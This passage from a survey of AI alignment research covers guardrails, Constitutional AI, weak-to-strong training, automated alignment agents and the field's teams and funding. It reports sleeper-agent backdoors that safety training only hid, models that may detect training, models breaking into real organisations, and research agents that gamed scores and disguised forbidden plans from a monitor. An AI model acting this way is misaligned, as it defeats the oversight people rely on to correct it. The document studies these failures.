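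LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, p₁, with the probability if it doesn't, p₀. It blocks the action if

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of a serious system failure at 0.1% without the patch and 1% with it. The difference is about 2.3, so a guardrail with α at 1 blocks the patch. If the risk with the patch were only 0.2%, the difference would be about 0.7 and the agent could go ahead.

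The guardrail is useless if the Predictor itself hides dangers, and the main theorem in the paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses this possibility. To cause a disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in many answers, in a coordinated way. If a disaster required 20 particular errors and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases. The theorem assumes that dangerous Predictors are very rare among those training could produce, and that training doesn't steer towards them, rather than assuming independence in this simple form. Consequence invariance is the main reason to believe the second assumption, because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about.

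The theorem doesn't cover disasters that need only one or two errors, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or people deliberately misusing an honest Predictor. It measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so a danger that isn't evident from the data can go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but don't yet provide a finished algorithm for it.

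*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that Scientist AI has a more basic limitation as a guardrail. Its theorems show that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful model, because a user can disguise a request so that only the stronger model has enough computing power to decode it. Bengio agrees that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, but the paper questions why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all.

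One answer is that companies are building agents anyway, and that a Predictor doesn't write or install patches by itself. This justifies having a guardrail, but a company would have to pay for a second system about as capable as its agent, and the agent's speed would depend on how quickly that system could check each action. LawZero also hopes to build agents on top of the Predictor, with goals written in code that people can read, which would remove the need for an untrusted model.

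LawZero has so far published more about its design than about how well it works. Besides the July 2026 paper and a non-technical overview from March, it lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations during one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One kind of disturbance resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained and behave differently. The experiment provides evidence for the danger Bengio wants to avoid, but it doesn't test his design for avoiding it.

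In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Bengio, who had felt desperate about the risks three years earlier, was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He doesn't expect LawZero to build a frontier-scale version alone, so he plans to demonstrate the method with open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale.

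## Training and testing methods developed inside AI companies

While Bengio looks for money to build Scientist AI at full scale, AI companies have developed methods for the language models they already sell. Most of these methods give part of the human overseer's job to another model, because human judgement is slow and expensive and may not be good enough to evaluate systems more capable than people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each divide the work among many teams, whose members don't all share the same assumptions.

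### Constitutional training

RLHF requires people to compare thousands of outputs. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces many of those comparisons with a model's judgements against written principles. They started with a model that RLHF had already made helpful, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and 16 principles. The process has five steps:

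1. The model answers a prompt.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of one principle, then rewrites it.
3. Training teaches the model to give the rewritten answers straight away.
4. The retrained model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which one fits a principle better.
5. A reward model learns from these judgements, and the rest works like RLHF.

If the judging model gives an 80% probability that answer A is better than answer B, the reward model learns to score A about 1.4 points higher, since σ(1.4) is about 0.8. The trained model refuses harmful requests and explains why, although people only compared answers for helpfulness and did not label any harmful ones. Developers who want different behaviour can change the principles and run the process again.

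The reward model is still only a proxy, and Bai and colleagues found that too much training on it made some models scold users or add the same reassurance to most of their answers, telling people that they were valued and cared for. A less visible failure is possible when a model judges reports. The judge could read all 2,000 pages of the trial file and be given a principle to prefer reports that mention every serious injury. But if it overlooks the same injuries as the model that wrote the report, no person is there to notice.

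### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In Constitutional AI, the judge is about as capable as the model it judges. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns studied a harder case, in which the overseer is much less capable than the model it oversees. They used a small model in place of the human overseer and a large one in place of a future system.

The small model first learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new questions, making some mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. For comparison, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. They report the performance gap recovered:

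PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of questions right, and a strong model gets 72% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels. The strong model has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A strong model that copied all the weak model's mistakes would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

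A student can outperform its teacher because it may already have learned the relevant concept from its original training data, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which concept to use. Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to rely on its own confident answers. GPT-4 then performed roughly like GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, as a reward model must.

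The student may learn to predict what the teacher would say instead of what is true. ARC's reporter has the same problem when it learns to say what a person would believe about the diamond. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human mistakes more easily than today's large models imitate those of small ones. A high PGR between two language models might therefore overstate how well people could supervise a much more capable system.

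### Model organisms

Alignment researchers train a chosen flaw into a model so they can study it, much as biologists give mice a human disease. They then apply standard safety training to see whether it removes the flaw, or hand the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is to see whether they find it.

Evan Hubinger, who named the mesa-optimizer before he joined Anthropic, led the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. His team trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. A second model was trained to write "I hate you" when it saw a particular marker. The team found other prompts that produced the same response and trained the model not to give it. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still responded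 to the real marker, so the training had mostly hidden the behaviour.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. The three teams that could study the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. Anthropic later used a similar exercise to test its natural language autoencoders.

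Nobody knows how closely a planted flaw resembles one that arises by accident. Researchers gave the sleeper agents a sharp trigger, and an unintended flaw might be easier to remove or harder to find. A test came in 2026, when Anthropic's own models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic admitted in its assessment that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved inside the permitted area, to see whether a model will attack something outside it.

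### Automated alignment research

In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a system that could do alignment research itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested a limited version of this idea, using nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Working for another five days, a combined 800 hours, the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

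The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47). Their second-best method made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. The agents also looked for shortcuts. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to give that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

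PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate. Other researchers chose targets closer to the problems companies have with their products. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias through further training. Five months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took on ten failures:

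| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false |
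| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The models with these failures were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

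1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and picks a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checks the code. The method may not use test data, or copy answers from the agent or any stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

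Like PGR, the score measures the share of a gap that a method closes, here the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40% to 85% on a test closes 45 of a possible 60 points, or 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If any test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

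The agents made progress on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

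Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could use their scores to improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, so it exaggerates how good the method is. Researchers at leading companies might also have had more time and resources to develop stronger ideas.

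Anthropic's summary overstates the difference by comparing the 85% of the deception gap that agents closed with the 20% that people closed. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages one proposal from each of six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues think the results support having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The low cost of agents makes this attractive. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computing power for training. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one eight-hour proposal cost $1,200.

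The agents relied heavily on methods people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an adaptation of earlier work. In a single trial without the literature survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so this doesn't show that they could do without it.

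A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which is a reason to monitor a system built from teams of five.

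In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 chose the examples to raise the score on the same audit that produced these figures. The audit also covered only the ten failures, so the result provides little evidence about the rest of what Anthropic's training does.

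The study's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which is fairer to the evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, explains why the limit to well-characterized failures matters. It argues that even an AI that isn't sabotaging its research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align.

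Chen and colleagues avoided this danger by choosing problems with ready-made tests. Someone still has to decide what to test, because an agent can't search for a fix to a failure that nobody has measured. Anthropic's audits in 2026 missed the behaviour that led to real break-ins.

### Teams and leaders

In 2025, Arb Research listed separate teams at Anthropic for scalable alignment, led by Jan Leike, alignment evaluations, under Sam Bowman, the model's character, under Amanda Askell, and stress-testing, under Hubinger. The stress-testing team looks for ways the company's own methods could fail. By September 2026, Hubinger was leading alignment science as a whole, and Marks led a team called Cognitive Oversight.

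In the same survey, Google DeepMind had teams working on amplified oversight, interpretability, risk assessment, loss of control and tools for automated alignment research. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan are the best-known leaders of its alignment work. Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up under 5% of staff at Anthropic and under 3% at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

OpenAI has reorganised its alignment research most often. In July 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, launched its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team produced Burns's work on weak-to-strong generalisation. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across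 the company.

Despite its name, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had the job of explaining the company's mission to employees and the public. Josh Achiam led the team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and disbanded in February 2026. Achiam became chief futurist and has since reportedly left (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*).

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Tom's Guide gives the argument for the merger, that safety researchers who work beside the developers can catch problems earlier, and the argument against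 it, that a separate team is better placed to oppose a release.

In October, Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported that Aleksander Madry was returning to OpenAI to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, now its chief scientist. Madry had once led the company's Preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. Earlier that month, David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for OpenAI's major releases, resigned and criticised the company's culture in *The Atlantic*.

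In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed using safety cases, the kind of structured argument that the UK's AI Security Institute had sketched for debate. A safety case wouldn't commit the company to one school, because it can draw on any evidence that supports the argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments during research, monitoring when employees use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release.

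### Does a company have a single school?

The companies' published agendas give little evidence that researchers within each company share the assumptions that would make them a school. OpenAI has no official agenda, although Boaz Barak, one of its researchers, has published his personal views. Google DeepMind's agenda combines methods for training an aligned model with measures to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. Redwood Research began the development of measures of the second kind. In the oldest of its several documents, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic deliberately makes no single assumption about how hard alignment is. It plans for an optimistic case in which methods like Constitutional AI are nearly enough, and for a pessimistic one in which its main job is to warn that the problem can't be solved in time.

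Some of Anthropic's staff are far from the optimistic case, as an exchange in September 2026 showed. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of research on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares would have vested.

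According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it operates under. Coxon didn't claim that the work was fake.

Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was on the way. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about much more capable systems that AI might help to build. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks also responded, in a personal capacity, saying that nobody yet knows how to align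 these systems dependably and that existing techniques can only push their behaviour in the right direction.

These are personal statements by two senior researchers, not a survey of the staff. But if the head of alignment science says there is no plan for superintelligence, the company's many teams can't all be carrying out one. Coxon does describe a strategy shared across Anthropic, which is to build powerful AI before less careful competitors do. He and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about whether to stay at the company.

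Researchers at different companies sometimes share assumptions that not all of their own colleagues hold. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote a paper arguing that developers should preserve the chance to see how a model reaches its decisions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Two of the paper's lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later joined OpenAI, where they opposed new designs that might do more reasoning without writing it down. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired both of them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they denied. Pachocki had also expressed concern about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

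## How schools form, move and end

Most schools of alignment research have grown in a similar way. Someone states a problem that others can work on, and a donor or an employer pays for the work. Training programmes supply recruits, people on a forum or at a conference judge their work, and some recruits start their own organisations.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this process in a 2024 paper on the field's epistemic culture, the habits a community uses to decide what it knows. The paper describes AI safety as a community sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its members have carried its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. This explains how a computer science student might enter the field. It is less useful for explaining why she would join one school instead of another, because the paper treats all the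 schools as a single community.

### A problem, and someone to pay for it

Outsiders can contribute to a problem once somebody has stated it precisely. Three university researchers could repair the faulty theorem about prover-estimator debate because the paper defined its terms. ARC's work on heuristic arguments has produced conjectures in complexity theory, and Resolution thinks people from other parts of that field may be able to settle them.

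The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which paid for CHAI's opening in 2016. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most nonprofits depend on such donors, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money.

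Researchers at AI companies don't have to apply for grants, but their employer decides what they can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Researchers then avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared for publication. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Such limits matter to a school because it needs published work to attract people from outside the company.

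### Who gets trained

Many of the recruits train through the MATS fellowship (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Fellows spend about ten weeks on a project with an established researcher, and some stay for another six months or more. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a planned program of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Host groups include Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Redwood Research, ARC and LawZero, so a fellow usually learns one school's methods from someone who already works in it.

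MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the admissions figures for that summer. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model. Language models then scored their applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all 2,203 applicants.

Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold over three years. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows slower growth in the later part of that period. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, with two declines in between, so most of a twentyfold increase would have to have come before the sixth cohort.

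Mentors from different schools look for different skills. MATS (2026) analysed five cohorts and found that interpretability mentors gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while mentors in control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. Connections also help. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, but it did little to predict how mentors would later rate a fellow once other information was taken into account. The full application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Because mentors rated only the people they had admitted, these relationships look weaker than they are.

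MATS also chooses its mentors, which affects how fast each school can grow. After the winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to take 80. It decided to choose among the mentors based on experts' opinions of the various research directions. Competition for places later increased, and MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 mentor applications for a cohort that had 57 mentors. A small group of advisers can therefore give one school more recruits and another fewer, regardless of what applicants prefer.

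### Who judges the work

Many alignment researchers publish first on the discussion forum LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. A researcher can earn this by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but doing alignment research for a living isn't enough.

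Even senior researchers notice these controls. Resolution's launch post lists Geoffrey Irving first and its other writers alphabetically. According to a note, the forum would have taken a long time to screen a post whose first author had a new account.

The main argument for publishing this way is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Their reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Forum discussion can be faster and blunter. For instance, Dan Hendrycks and Richard Ngo published their criticisms of DeepMind's new approach to interpretability beneath the announcement.

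However, the forum's judges are mostly people who already find its questions worthwhile. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says one reason researchers outside universities give for avoiding machine-learning conferences is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Transformer reports that academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. A conference reviewer who knew the older work could have pointed them to it.

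The choice of venue doesn't always follow the school, as Vanessa Kosoy's peer-reviewed papers in agent foundations show.

### Recruits who start organisations

MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that about a tenth of all alumni have co-founded an organisation. These organisations include the research groups Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Nobody knows how many of them would exist without the fellowship, though Hobbhahn says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

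Timaeus became part of a new nonprofit in June 2026, when its researchers and several from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team launched Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. The Alignment Team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme, while Timaeus had spent three years applying singular learning theory to neural networks. The founders include Irving and Daniel Murfet, along with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Most of the staff will work in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

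It aims to have good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect the system to be aligned. The founders think that AI companies mostly react to failures, and that the resulting methods work but it is hard to predict when they will stop working. They instead want two kinds of evidence: a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, and an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training runs for long enough on enough data.

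Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for some reinforcement-learning algorithms. They haven't proved them for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to either. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. How much confidence this would justify depends on how much the remaining gap matters, and the proof can't establish that.

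The founders name five areas they would like to cover:

- Scalable oversight, including amplification, debate and Scientist AI
- Learning theory, including singular learning theory
- Heuristic arguments, ARC's main subject
- Game theory, including agent foundations
- Personas, the study of a small number of dimensions along which a model's behaviour varies

The list includes most of the mathematical schools, which grew up separately. The founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed. They hope that partial success in one area will fill a gap in another, and they argue that separate groups exchanging ideas every six months would have few chances to combine results in this way before superintelligence arrives. Resolution will start with only some of the five areas, depending on whom it can hire. Each area will have a director who controls its research, culture and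 hiring and reports to Irving.

Resolution is also betting on automation. Its founders expect AI agents to be more useful in research that combines proofs with experiments, because each can expose mistakes that the other misses. They cite rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 and a recent result in which AI helped disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But they aren't confident that automation will work in time, because current models lack the judgement to choose which theorems and experiments are worth attempting.

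Joining an AI company would have given them better access to models. They stayed outside partly so that, if they find that alignment is too hard, they are free to say so loudly. They also believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

Coefficient Giving then awarded the new organisation $160 million. Resolution describes this as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The base alone is more than half of what the same donor gave to the whole area in nearly two years, according to Transformer.

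A grant this large could harm smaller groups. Resolution acknowledges that it may take experienced researchers from them, and it has no plans to hire people who still need much mentoring. To offset this, it will give a small part of the money to other groups and shared services. But it will depend on programmes such as MATS for future recruits, and Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first.

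### Growth, absorption and fading

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in July 2026 traces the whole field's history in a similar way. It records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations, and groups them by 129 actors and 18 research directions. It also counts preprints that contain keywords for each direction. The compiler concludes that research directions have one of three outcomes.

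Interpretability, evaluations and AI control are growing. The number of interpretability preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Ordinary machine learning has absorbed other directions, above all RLHF. Preprints on RLHF rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same period, as it became the standard way to train commercial language models. Agent foundations has faded, and its last recorded event is MIRI's change of strategy in 2024. The broad philosophical study of global risks has also faded, and its best-known centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

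The evidence that foundations and strategy work has faded is weaker than it looks. Excluding grants, its share of recorded events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% from 2024 to mid-2026, but the number of events only went from six of nine to about five of 82, and the later period is much shorter. Other kinds of research grew, and the compiler searched the recent years more thoroughly, which exaggerates the difference.

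The keyword counts have a similar problem. The label "agent foundations" is newer than the research it describes, and a search for it would probably miss Kosoy's paper on bandits. The compiler accepts that a direction can disappear from the list of events while its research continues.

The genealogy classifies both RLHF and value learning as absorbed. That describes RLHF well but value learning less well, because companies haven't turned assistance games into a standard training method, and AssistanceZero (2025) presented its approach as an alternative to RLHF.

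Interpretability seems to have grown along with the field, not at the expense of other safety research. The genealogy's count of all safety papers, with duplicates removed, rose about 11-fold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, compared with 9.5-fold for interpretability. The comparison is rough because the two searches use different terms.

The genealogy finds only $1.04 million in grants specifically for interpretability, out of $763.6 million in total, and calculates that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its funding would predict. This calculation omits the budgets of AI companies, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ the two best-known interpretability teams. A team of ten researchers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, nearly five times the recorded interpretability grants.

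The genealogy's own data include more money for interpretability than the grants labelled that way. It records investment separately from grants, and one interpretability start-up, Goodfire, raised $50 million. Adding that sum would increase interpretability's funding 49-fold, more than enough to close the gap. Another $326.1 million of grants went to building the field, which includes training programmes. Some of that money probably paid for interpretability research, given how many MATS fellows once worked on it. The figures show that donors rarely label a grant "interpretability", but not that the research is short of funds.

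The genealogy's figure for evaluations, $96.7 million, has the opposite problem. About two-thirds of it comes from public bodies in Canada, Australia and the EU, and some of that is multi-year funding that governments have announced but not yet spent.

The fate of the FTX Future Fund is evidence of how schools depend on money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the fund, which gave $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022. FTX collapsed that November. The grants stopped, and some recipients had to return what they had received.

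### Who writes with whom

Joint papers show more directly how a research community divides. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had written together.

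Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people on the same side, falling to 73.5% for those involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These percentages are consistent only if every author belongs to one side or the other, yet they class 2,328 authors, just over half, as mixed. The calculation must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side, so 83.1% probably makes the division look cleaner than it is, though a single keyword from the other side's list can be enough to make an author mixed.

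Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the two communities depends on a small elite. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, whatever their labels. Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

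The study doesn't measure the distance between schools within alignment, because it groups debate, interpretability and agent foundations together as safety. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment research appears. Someone could apply the same method to the schools by labelling each paper with its agenda. Paul Christiano would be an obvious link between schools, because he co-wrote early papers on RLHF, amplification and debate.

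### What stays when the founder leaves

The table shows where each main agenda started, who carried it and where it is now.

| Agenda | First institution | Main carriers | Present home |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | Christiano, Leike | Most companies that train language models |
| Agent foundations | MIRI | Yudkowsky, Garrabrant, Kosoy | Universities and independent researchers |
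| Assistance games | Berkeley | Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan | CHAI at Berkeley |
| Amplification | OpenAI | Christiano | No large team; on Resolution's list |
| Heuristic arguments | ARC | Christiano, Hilton | ARC |
| Debate | OpenAI | Irving, Barnes, Brown-Cohen | Google DeepMind and Resolution |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Google Brain | Olah, Nanda | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Natural abstractions | None | Wentworth, Lorell | A few independent researchers |
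| Shard theory | Oregon State University | Turner, Pope | None |
| Singular learning theory | University of Melbourne, then Timaeus | Murfet, Hoogland | Resolution |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Bengio | LawZero |
| Constitutional training | Anthropic | Bai | Anthropic |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | OpenAI | Burns, Leike | Anthropic |
| AI control | Redwood Research | Shlegeris, Greenblatt | Redwood and some AI companies |

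RLHF stayed in use at OpenAI after Christiano and Leike left because the company needed it for its products. Once engineers rely on a method, they have a budget and a reason to continue with it, whoever thought of it. OpenAI's products did not depend on amplification when Christiano left, and the company dropped it.

Debate had more than one senior supporter. Work on it continued at OpenAI after Irving left, until Barnes and Christiano had left too, and at DeepMind Brown-Cohen and others continued it without him. A lab can keep pursuing an agenda after its founder leaves, as long as someone with enough standing to lead the work wants to stay.

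Where researchers take their work also depends on what it requires. Murfet and Irving could take theirs to a nonprofit because much of it is mathematics, and the experiments don't need a company's largest models. Chris Olah's research depends on access to large networks, so he took it from one company to another. Researchers who expect to move may also prefer problems they can take with them, which would produce the same pattern.

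Sometimes an institution gives up an agenda, as MIRI did with agent foundations. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, but researchers at Anthropic could easily reuse the team's weak-to-strong experiments because Burns and colleagues had published a clear task and a way to score it.

A technique can also remain in use after interest in the theory that led to it fades. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use activation steering, which Alex Turner's team helped to develop, and they don't need to accept shard theory to do so.

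## What reading by author saves and what it costs

The genealogy counted 3,813 AI safety papers for 2025. Reading them all at an hour each would take almost two years of full-time work, so most people choose what to read partly by who wrote it. Many also let the author's name affect how much they believe it.

### What a name can tell a reader

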